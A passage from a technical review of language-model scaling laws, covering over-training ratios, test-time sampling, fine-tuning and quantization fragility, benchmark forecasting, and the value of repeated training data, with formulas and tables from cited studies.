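Adding a 1.4-billion-parameter run at the ordinary ratio brought the compute for this fit to $2.7\times10^{20}$ FLOP, about a twentieth of what the 6.9-billion-parameter model took. Chaining the two formulas predicted that model's average error rate to within 0.05% of its value, and the over-trained model's to within 3.6%. The 0.05% figure is partly luck, since the same prediction was off by 2.9% on RefinedWeb. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter run, the prediction was off by 10.6% on RedPajama. Individual tasks were much harder to predict, with errors of up to 82%.

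### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Sardana and colleagues went much further in ratio. They trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on fresh web text and code. The grid thins out quickly as models grow:

| Parameters | Highest tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 10,000 |
| 370 million | 1,000 |
| 750 million | 500 |
| 1.3 billion | 250 |
| 2.5 billion | 500 |
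| 6 billion | 20 |

Loss kept falling at every model size, with no sign of a plateau, and average benchmark scores rose as it fell. The lines of loss against compute were nearly parallel at ratios from 20 to 500, as the fixed-ratio formula predicts.

They take the missing plateau as evidence against Harm de Vries's idea of a critical model size, below which no amount of text would let a model match a larger compute-optimal one. But a missing plateau is compatible with a critical size, since the additive law itself implies one, as the first section showed. Under the refitted constants, doubling the text of a 150-million-parameter model from 0.75 to 1.5 trillion tokens still lowers its loss by 0.02 nats, although more text can't reduce its size term of 0.69 nats.

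Their next experiment bears more directly on prediction. They fitted the additive law four times, each time admitting runs at higher ratios:

| Runs included | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $B$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 26 | 0.17 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 40 | 0.98 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 36 | 0.95 |
| All, up to 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 139 | 1.45 |

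The law fitted at ordinary ratios overestimates what extra text is worth. For the last doubling of the 150-million-parameter model's data, from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, it predicts a gain of about 0.06 nats, while the law fitted to all runs predicts about 0.03. (The printed constants are rounded, so these are rough figures.)

Adding the longer runs to the fit lowers the predicted gain from extra text, even though $\beta$ rises and a larger exponent by itself means a faster decline. This happens because the estimate of the irreducible loss $E$, in the table's last column, also rises. Runs at up to 100 tokens per parameter hardly constrain $E$, and fitting them alone gives an implausible 0.17 nats, so almost all of the loss appears removable with more parameters and text. The longer runs show the curve flattening, which raises the estimate to 1.45 nats and leaves much less loss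 for extra text to remove.

Even when fitted to all the runs, the additive formula described the longest 150-million-parameter runs poorly, and Sardana and colleagues conclude that it isn't flexible enough to cover small and large models at once. This is consistent with the interaction between size and data described in the previous section. But part of the misfit may come from the training recipe, because the run at 10,000 tokens per parameter used batches six times as large as those in the other 150-million-parameter runs, and small models are sensitive to batch size. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters, also reports diminishing returns from over-training.

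These results don't really contradict those of Gadre and colleagues, who extrapolated compute by a factor of 300 but the ratio of tokens to parameters by only a factor of 2. The law failed in the test that extrapolated the ratio by a factor of 100.

Later work supports this reading. In the previous section's test, Videau and colleagues predicted the Farseer runs that used the most compute from those that used less. A separate power law in compute for each ratio had an average error of 0.86% at 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, less than half the additive law's. The law with an outer exponent had an even lower error, 0.42%. So the loss at a fixed ratio follows a power law closely, and the additive law errs in relating one ratio to another. *InfoLaw* (2026) likewise reports nearly parallel curves at two degrees of over-training, and its formula, fitted at the lower degree, predicted the loss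 at the higher one.

### Many answers to each question

Sardana and colleagues count the compute used for serving but assume it doesn't affect quality. A developer can also use more compute during serving to improve quality, by drawing several answers from the model and keeping a correct one. Roberts and colleagues add this choice to the problem in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*.

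Their measure of success is the chance that at least one of $s$ answers is right. One answer costs about $2N$ FLOP per token, so a serving budget of $C_{\text{inf}}$ per token allows $s = C_{\text{inf}}/(2N)$ answers. Halving the model doubles the number of attempts. They extend the additive law, applied to the loss on a benchmark task, with a term for the number of answers:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{s^{\gamma}}$$

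With both budgets fixed, the minimum lies where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{\gamma G}{s^{\gamma}}$$

The last term is new. With a larger model, the same compute now allows fewer attempts as well as fewer training tokens, so the best model is smaller than the usual condition implies.

A second version predicts accuracy instead of loss. Roberts and colleagues model the spread of question difficulty with a beta distribution, whose shape depends on the predicted loss. They need the spread because the average chance of a correct answer hides differences between questions. If a model always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, its average is 50% and a second attempt doesn't help, but treating every question as a coin toss would predict 75% after two attempts.

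Both versions, fitted to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, moved the best plan far towards over-training at every budget. The trained models show the same shift. At a training budget of $2.56\times10^{19}$ FLOP, the standard choice for LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, was a model with 455 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. With a serving budget equal to one pass through a 1-billion-parameter model, the best choice was a model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. That serving budget allowed 27 attempts with the smaller model and two with the larger one, and the success rates were 49.9% and 27.3% respectively.

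To test the forecasts, they fitted the laws to 85 existing models from Porian and colleagues' study and predicted the performance of 21 new, heavily over-trained ones. The loss version was off by 2.8% and the accuracy version by 8.4%, and both somewhat overestimated how well the new models would do. Sardana and colleagues found an error in the same direction. The training settings may be partly responsible here too, because they stayed the same at every size and ratio.

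The best over-trained model beat the standard one on all eight tasks, and the preference for small models persisted after fine-tuning, though it was weaker. These results supported the direction of the forecast, but the size of the advantage is less certain. On five tasks, the standard model had 901 million parameters and only about 5 tokens per parameter at this budget, so the comparison was partly with an under-trained model. Success rates were also tiny on several tasks, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on the science questions of ARC-Easy.

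The result applies only where someone can identify a correct answer, for instance by running code or checking a proof, because a question counts as solved if any answer is right. The forecasts also extend to $10^{25}$ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in the experiments. Agreement between the two versions is weak support for extrapolating that far, because both contain the same additive law.

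### The gap between the tests and current models

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and that recent open models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Among larger models, the dataset behind Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 96 tokens per parameter for Qwen2-72B and 26 for Nemotron-4 340B, both from 2024.

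The tests don't cover the typical model, which has 1 to 10 billion parameters and is trained on about a thousand tokens per parameter. At 500 tokens per parameter or more, the largest model tested had 2.5 billion parameters in Sardana and colleagues' study and 1.4 billion in Gadre and colleagues'. Above 1,000 tokens per parameter, the largest had about 150 million. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained with three times as many tokens per parameter and almost a hundred times as much compute as the model in the best successful prediction.

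There is good evidence that over-trained models keep improving and that their loss at a given ratio of tokens to parameters follows a smooth curve as they grow. I would be surprised if that broke down at 8 billion parameters, but none of these studies has checked.

There is much weaker evidence that the additive law, when fitted at ordinary tokens-per-parameter ratios, can predict loss at extreme ones. At those ratios, it has tended to predict a lower loss than models actually reach.

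A developer can avoid most of that risk by training the small runs at the planned ratio. At a fixed ratio, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 100-million-parameter model at 1,900 tokens per parameter takes 1/6,400 of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter run. With a series of such models, the developer has to extrapolate only in size, where predictions have worked. But a fit at a single ratio can't show whether 1,900 was a sensible choice.

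## What over-training does to fine-tuning, compression and benchmark scores

Small runs at the planned ratio may predict an over-trained model's loss very well. But developers rarely release a model straight after pre-training, the first stage of training. They usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Many also compress it to make it cheaper to run, and they judge it by benchmark scores. A lower loss after pre-training doesn't guarantee that the model will be better after fine-tuning or compression, or that it will score higher on benchmarks.

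### Fine-tuning after very long pre-training

The best-known warning that longer pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to the last one, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant dialogues, the last checkpoint did worse than the one at 2.3 trillion tokens, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on the science questions of ARC. It was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pre-training. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so one badly chosen rate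 can't explain the drop.

The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect began at around 2,500 in the small model, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are less susceptible to it.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pre-trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer the pre-training, the more the noise raised the loss on web text. With enough noise, the noisy models' loss first fell and then rose as pre-training got longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. When they tuned the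 rate for each model, longer pre-training still eventually raised the loss on web text for four of six fine-tuning tasks, and for two tasks it also made the model worse at the task itself.

Their theory uses a two-layer linear network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs. Such a network learns the components of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning component $n$, with strength $\sigma_n$, lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. It also gives the network larger weights, which amplify any noise in the parameters. If the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, the extra loss from this is $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$, so the net change is

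$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2 = \sigma_n\left(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n\right)$$

Learning a component helps on balance if it is stronger than $2d\gamma^2$ and hurts if it is weaker. The model learns progressively weaker components as pre-training continues, so further pre-training eventually hurts, and this happens sooner when the noise is larger.

Suppose pre-training needs a component to have strength $\sigma_n$ and the fine-tuning task needs it to have strength $\tau_n$. If the network has learned the component, moving it to $\tau_n$ adds $(\tau_n-\sigma_n)^2$ to the pre-training loss. A component the network never learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so it contributes $\sigma_n^2$ to that loss both before and after. Learning the component therefore leads to a higher pre-training loss after fine-tuning when $\tau_n$ is more than twice $\sigma_n$. The proof that over-training must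 hurt applies only to fine-tuning tasks that differ this much from pre-training. A penalty on moving the parameters delays the harm, but the model then learns the new task less well.

### Learning-rate decay or token count

Later work largely confirms that models can become more fragile late in pre-training, but attributes this more to the learning rate than to the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, base their explanation on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is above $2/\eta$, every step increases the distance, so training can't stay there. Lowering the learning rate lets the model settle in a sharper minimum, where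 the same change to the parameters raises the loss more. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, and there is some evidence but no proof that this explanation holds for them.

The most telling case is SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal representations by about the same amount at any point in the constant phase, but by much more once the rate began to fall. The model also began to forget much more of its earlier skills at that point. By then it had seen over 3,000 tokens per parameter, more than OLMo-1B had when its problems began. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

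Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested removing learning rate decay as a remedy. They pre-trained models with and without decay and tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table compares the models without decay with the best result from any schedule with decay.

| Model | Extra loss after pre-training | Benchmark average before fine-tuning | Benchmark average after fine-tuning |
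|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, shorter run | 0.071 | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion parameters, shorter run | 0.127 | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |

The constant learning rate scored higher after fine-tuning in all three comparisons, although a planner who chose the schedule by loss would have rejected it. The gains are small, and the average covers only three benchmarks. Across the seven schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, Yano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.71 between sharpness and the score after fine-tuning, which is suggestive at best with so few points.

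Learning-rate decay can't easily explain all of the sensitivity. In Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, the learning rate ended at zero regardless of token count, yet sensitivity still grew with more tokens. But a longer run with gradual decay spends more steps at low learning rates, so these runs may not fully separate the effect of decay from that of token count. SmolLM3 is good evidence that training on thousands of tokens per parameter needn't make a model fragile before decay starts, but weaker evidence that token count doesn't matter afterwards.

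The fine-tuning learning rate also matters. In four models with about a billion parameters each, Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates caused more forgetting even when fine-tuning reached the same training loss. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the shift in the model's representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss, so larger steps shift the representations more for the same reduction. They recommend the lowest rate that still gives good results on the new task, but their experiments don't show what that rate is because they measured progress by training loss.

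### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to one of 16 levels reduces it to 4 bits and the model to about 4 gigabytes. The model also generates text faster, because much of the time is spent moving parameters from memory to the processor. But rounding changes every parameter slightly, much like the noise in the fine-tuning experiments.

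Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a law for the damage. They pre-trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, at various precisions, and rounded the parameters afterwards. For models trained at 16 bits, rounding to $P$ bits raised the loss by about

$$\delta = C_T\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma_P}$$

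The fitted exponents $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ were similar, so the damage is roughly a power of the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as bits are removed. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the damage.

More text lowers the data term of the additive law but raises $\delta$. Setting the two slopes equal gives the point where further training starts to hurt the compressed model:

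$$D_{\text{crit}} = \left(\frac{\beta B\,N^{\gamma_N}\,e^{P/\gamma_P}}{\gamma_D\,C_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta+\gamma_D}}$$

Larger models and higher precision delay the point at which more pre-training raises the loss after rounding. In the smallest models, Kumar and colleagues observed this rise after coarse rounding, so the effect is not only an extrapolation.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the explanation. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, covering models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They then trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered its learning rate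 at different points between 10 and 100 billion tokens. The damage after the learning rate fell was about the same each time, although the tokens per parameter rose tenfold.

They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original cosine schedule, the damage again grew with the number of tokens. With a constant learning rate and a short final decay, it didn't grow in a 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter one. The smaller model gets more than twice as many tokens per parameter from the same text, so that ratio may still have some effect. But the law's main trend depends so much on the schedule that developers using a different schedule can't rely on the law to decide when to stop training.

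The damage also depends on other training choices. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate reduced it, in some cases without raising the ordinary loss. Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase gave a worse model at full precision than learning-rate decay did, but a better one after rounding to 3 bits. They also found that the curvature of the loss rose with the decay, as it did in the fine-tuning studies. They suggest testing compressed versions while choosing the settings for a large run.

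Kumar and colleagues' other law covers training at low precision, where the model can adapt to the rounding. It replaces $N$ in the additive law with an effective number of parameters, which for a single precision $P$ throughout the model is

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\left(1 - e^{-P/\bar\gamma}\right)^3$$

If training cost is proportional to precision, the estimated best precision is 7 to 8 bits at any compute budget. When the model size is fixed in advance, the best precision rises slowly with compute, so a heavily over-trained model should use more bits.

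The idea of an effective parameter count that approaches $N$ as precision increases has held up better. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps it, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives it for a simple model when the rounding error is the same for large and small values, as in integer formats. When the error is proportional to the value, as in floating-point formats, the effective model size doesn't shrink. In both cases, low precision reduces the effective amount of data, an effect that Kumar and colleagues' formula leaves out.

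### Training an over-trained model further

Developers also reuse old models as a starting point for more pre-training, for instance on computer code, or enlarge them by copying layers and then train the bigger model. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the first stage affects the second in over 450 runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. For $D_1$ tokens in the first stage and $D_2$ in the second, they found

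$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\ln D_1} + E$$

The first factor represents the advantage of starting from a better base model. But the exponent on the second-stage tokens shrinks with the logarithm of $D_1$, so a base model pre-trained for longer gains less from each doubling of the new text.

The shrinking exponent clearly improves the fit. Liew and Kato predicted each run from the others. For a 100-million-parameter model that they doubled in size, the typical error was 0.0028 with the shrinking exponent, 0.0078 with a constant exponent, and 0.0103 with a law that adds separate terms for the two stages. For further training on code, the improvement was smaller, from 0.0021 to 0.0016.

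Learning-rate decay doesn't fully explain this effect. Liew and Kato also started some second stages from checkpoints saved before the decay, and the shrinking exponent was just as useful. In runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, longer pre-training led to larger gradients in the second stage, which may mean the starting point was harder to optimize from.

The derivative of $\ln(L-E)$ with respect to $\ln D_1$ is $-\alpha_1+\alpha_3\ln D_2$, so extra first-stage tokens help less as $D_2$ grows, but they still help while $D_2$ is below $e^{\alpha_1/\alpha_3}$. Beyond that point, the formula predicts that a base model with less pre-training ends up better. Liew and Kato looked for this reversal by training a tiny enlarged model to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but differences between random seeds were too large to tell whether it occurred. They didn't find it in a 1-billion-parameter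 model either.

Training from scratch can catch up with growing a smaller trained model. In one comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model grown from one half its size was ahead of one trained from scratch at first, but fell behind after enough second-stage tokens. The comparison leaves out the compute used in the first stage. That is fair for someone who already has the small model, but it makes reuse look more efficient than it is for someone planning both stages.

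### From compute to benchmark scores

Most attempts to forecast benchmark scores take two steps. A scaling law first predicts the loss, or the probability the model gives to the correct answers, and a second curve then converts this into a score. Gadre and colleagues successfully predicted the average over 17 tasks this way, but single tasks were much harder to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the second step on each of the 46 tasks in that study. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

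The conversion from loss to benchmark score also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections by plotting their benchmark scores against their loss. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the models followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text, but one collection looked much better than the other when it was measured on code. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the text reversed which collection looked better.

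Scores on the same task can follow different patterns in different research groups' models. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell across Gadre and colleagues' models but improved steadily across another group's, which were tested on a version with a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

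Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skip the loss and predict accuracy $Q$ directly from compute, for models at a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This gives an S-shaped curve that starts near zero and approaches 100%. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The study covers twelve benchmarks and 130 training runs, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. The law was fitted to runs of up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times that compute with an average error of 2 percentage points. The errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

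In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies. But the two-step versions also fitted the smaller runs less well on average, so better-chosen curves might narrow the gap.

For other ratios, they use the additive law without the irreducible term:

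$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The average error on held-out runs, which included all those at 160 tokens per parameter, was 1.8 points.

Mathematics problems that need a written solution are a harder test, because a small model almost never gets one right. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection. They measured the chance of solving a problem in at least one of $k$ attempts. For GSM8K, a scaling law in compute gave useful forecasts for one or 100 attempts only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The error in the logarithm of the success rate was then about 10%, so a true rate of 5% could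 be forecast as anything from 3.7% to 6.7%.

A law based on the probability that the model assigns to a reference solution was much more stable. Its constants barely changed when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would also have to predict that probability first, so forecasting would again take two steps.

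The fitted limits are specific to the Pythia models and their training text, and should not be read as limits on language models in general. With one attempt per problem, the irreducible term of the compute law for GSM8K was about 2, which would cap the success rate at $e^{-2}$, or 14%, however large the compute budget. The law with separate terms for parameters and tokens puts the cap at 2%. Krajewski and colleagues' larger models, which had mathematical text in their training data, solved more than half of the GSM8K problems.

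The 39% success rate and the 2-point errors are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Lourie and colleagues counted how many tasks on a long list show a usable trend in one set of models. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, scores rose more than 10 points above chance on only eight of the twelve benchmarks, and scores on the code and mathematics tests stayed at chance.

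A forecast therefore has a good chance of being accurate when the small models already score well above chance, the training data and the form of the test stay the same, and the target is at most 10 to 100 times larger than the largest run in the fit. It also needs either a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters or fitted runs at several ratios. Even the direct law is largely untested for heavily over-trained models, since Krajewski and colleagues stopped at 160 tokens per parameter. They also fitted it to base models, so it may not predict scores after fine-tuning. At several thousand tokens per parameter, OLMo-1B's scores before and after fine-tuning moved in opposite directions.

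## What a repeated token is worth

A developer who runs short of text has to decide how often to repeat it, but the additive law counts repeated tokens as new, which causes large errors. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) applied the unchanged law to 182 runs of 1 to 500 epochs, and the law explained only 14% of the variation in loss.

### Effective tokens

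Their remedy keeps the additive law but replaces $D$ with the number of effective tokens, $D'$. This is the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful as the repeated text. Suppose a model trains once on $U$ unique tokens and then repeats them $R$ times, for $R+1$ epochs in total. If each pass is worth a fixed fraction $1-\delta$ of the one before, then

$$D' = U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2U + \dots + (1-\delta)^R U$$

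The repeats form a geometric series, which adds up to $U\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(1-(1-\delta)^R\right)$. Write $R^*$ for $(1-\delta)/\delta$. When $\delta$ is small, $1-\delta$ is close to $e^{-1/R^*}$, so

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

With few repeats, $D'$ is almost equal to the number of tokens seen. As repeats increase, the exponential term approaches zero and $D'$ levels off at $U(1+R^*)$.

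To estimate $R^*$, Muennighoff and colleagues first fitted the ordinary additive law to 54 of the Chinchilla study's data points for C4, the web collection they trained on. They got $E = 1.87$, $A = 521$, $B = 1488$ and a shared exponent of 0.353. They then held these values fixed and fitted $R^*$ to the 182 runs, which gave 15.4. At that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before, and training on the same text any number of times is worth at most 16.4 times as much as a single pass. The table applies this to 100 billion unique tokens.

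| Epochs | Tokens seen | Effective tokens | Worth of a token in the last epoch | Data term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 0.97 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.85 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.39 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.08 | 0.075 |
| No limit | – | 1.64 trillion | 0 | 0.073 |

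At four epochs the data term is only 0.003 nats higher than it would be with 400 billion fresh tokens. After 40 epochs, further repetition gives almost no improvement.

Other researchers have adopted the law. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), for example, uses it to compare how much diffusion and autoregressive language models gain from repeated text.

### Excess parameters

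The law has a second part, which is easy to overlook. Muennighoff and colleagues argue that a model far too large for its unique text gains little from its extra parameters, and they discount those in the same way. Let $U_N$ be the compute-optimal model size for a single pass over the unique text, about one parameter for every 20 tokens. For a model larger than that, let $R_N = N/U_N - 1$. The effective number of parameters is then

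$$N' = U_N + U_N R_N^*\left(1 - e^{-R_N/R_N^*}\right)$$

with a fitted $R_N^*$ of 5.3. For smaller models, $N' = N$.

With 100 billion unique tokens, $U_N$ is about 5.1 billion parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20.4 billion parameters, the optimal size for 400 billion fresh tokens, on four epochs of the 100 billion unique tokens instead. Under the law, this model's effective size is only 16.8 billion parameters. That raises the size term by almost 0.009 nats, nearly three times as much as the repetition raises the data term. Attributing the whole increase in loss to the data would make the four epochs worth 308 billion fresh tokens, and a repeated token worth 0.69 of a fresh one on average, instead of 0.91. The figure of 373 billion by itself applies only to models of up to about 5 billion parameters.

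The value of 15.4 for $R^*$ depends on the discount on parameters. In a version of the law that discounted only the data, $R^*$ fell to 2.9, and the fit was only slightly worse, explaining 74% of the variation instead of 78%. With that value, four epochs are worth 287 billion tokens and unlimited epochs 392 billion. Using 15.4 without the parameter discount therefore overstates the value of repetition, except for small models. $R^*$ also varies between studies. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, fits to small models trained for up to three epochs gave values as low as about 0.8.

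Because $R_N^*$ is smaller than $R^*$, extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs do, so under the law, more of any additional compute should go to epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this at $9.3\times10^{21}$ FLOP with 25 billion unique tokens. The model sized by their law had 27% fewer parameters than the one sized by the Chinchilla law and reached a lower loss. They also argue that Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model trained for 4.25 epochs on mostly scientific text, should have had about 40 billion parameters and been trained for almost 13 epochs.

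### The experiments behind the four-epoch rule

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion training tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. They always repeated the whole dataset, reshuffled it after each epoch and measured the loss on held-out text.

The main comparison held model size and total tokens fixed and varied only the amount of unique text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. The full law predicts a gap of about 0.7%. Benchmark scores also hardly changed at four epochs, but they fell with more repetition. For models with 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on 19 tasks, scaled so that guessing counts as zero, was 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after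 44. Models trained on OSCAR, a noisier web collection, showed the same trend in loss. These results are the source of the rule that up to four epochs are about as good as fresh text.

"About as good" is a fair description of the difference in loss, but it slightly understates the difference in compute. A 0.5% increase in loss is around 0.011 nats, and by the study's constants, a run on fresh text could reach the higher loss with about 17% less compute. That difference is modest if no more fresh text is available.

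Training past four epochs can still improve a model. The four-epoch rule compares repeated text with fresh text at the same compute, but a developer who has run out of fresh text has to choose between repeating and stopping. In the same experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues found meaningful gains up to about 16 epochs, and a model with 146 million parameters and only 100 million unique tokens did best at 59 epochs.

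The law is less reliable at high repetition. It assumes that more epochs never hurt a model, so the team removed most of the runs in which they did. The law clearly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs.

### Heavier repetition

Two other studies from around the same time found that repetition did much more harm. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained every model on 100 billion tokens, of which 3% to 90% came from a small subset repeated many times and the rest were unique text. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making up 10% of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as one half its size. The damage was small with either a few repeats or a very large number, and greatest in between, at about the point where the model had memorized the subset. Hernandez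 and colleagues suspect that memorizing it took up much of the model's capacity.

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, repeated all of their training data, but far more often. They trained T5 models, which fill in masked parts of a text, on about 34 billion tokens. These were either all unique, or about 540 million unique tokens seen 64 times, or 134 million seen 256 times. Performance fell with repetition, and fell more for larger models. The largest model, with 134 million unique tokens, did worse than the next largest with 540 million, despite using more compute.

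These results don't contradict the four-epoch rule, since neither study's damage came from a few passes over a large corpus. By the effective-token law, a repeated token is worth on average 24% of a fresh one after 64 passes, and 6% after 256. But the law's formula for $D'$ doesn't include model size, and both studies found that size mattered. Hernandez and colleagues found that 122 passes over the subset barely harmed models below 100 million parameters but clearly harmed larger ones. Xue and colleagues separated size from compute by sharing parameters between layers and by using mixture-of-experts models. More parameters at similar compute made the damage worse, while more compute with the same parameters had no clear effect.

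### Larger models on the same text

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, studied the effect of size directly. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, drawing documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models did nearly as well with a small pool as without repeats, while larger ones fell further and further behind. If $L_\infty$ is the loss without repeats and $K$ the number of documents in the pool, the relative increase in loss followed

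$$\frac{L - L_\infty}{L_\infty} \approx a\,C^{\beta}K^{-\gamma}$$

where $\beta$ is a new exponent, unrelated to the one in the additive law. The formula predicted the losses with an average error of 0.8%. It also points to a trap for planners, because a series of small runs on limited text can look perfectly normal and still underestimate the loss of the main run.

It is weaker evidence that larger models tolerate repetition less, because at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model ten times as large sees ten times as many tokens and so makes ten times as many passes over the same pool. But Kazdan and colleagues report that a formula based only on the number of passes could substantially underestimate the loss in the worst case, which suggests that size has some effect of its own.

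They also question what counts as a repeat. In more capable models, a document and its translation push the parameters in increasingly similar directions, much as two copies would. Large collections also contain more near-duplicates in meaning than the trend in small ones predicts, and a synthetic collection showed this excess at a tenth of the size. If these effects matter in practice, $U$ is smaller for a large model than the token count suggests, because some nominally fresh text is already partly repeated. But the team couldn't afford to train models large enough to test this, and their training runs used exact copies as a worst case.

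### Unique text per parameter

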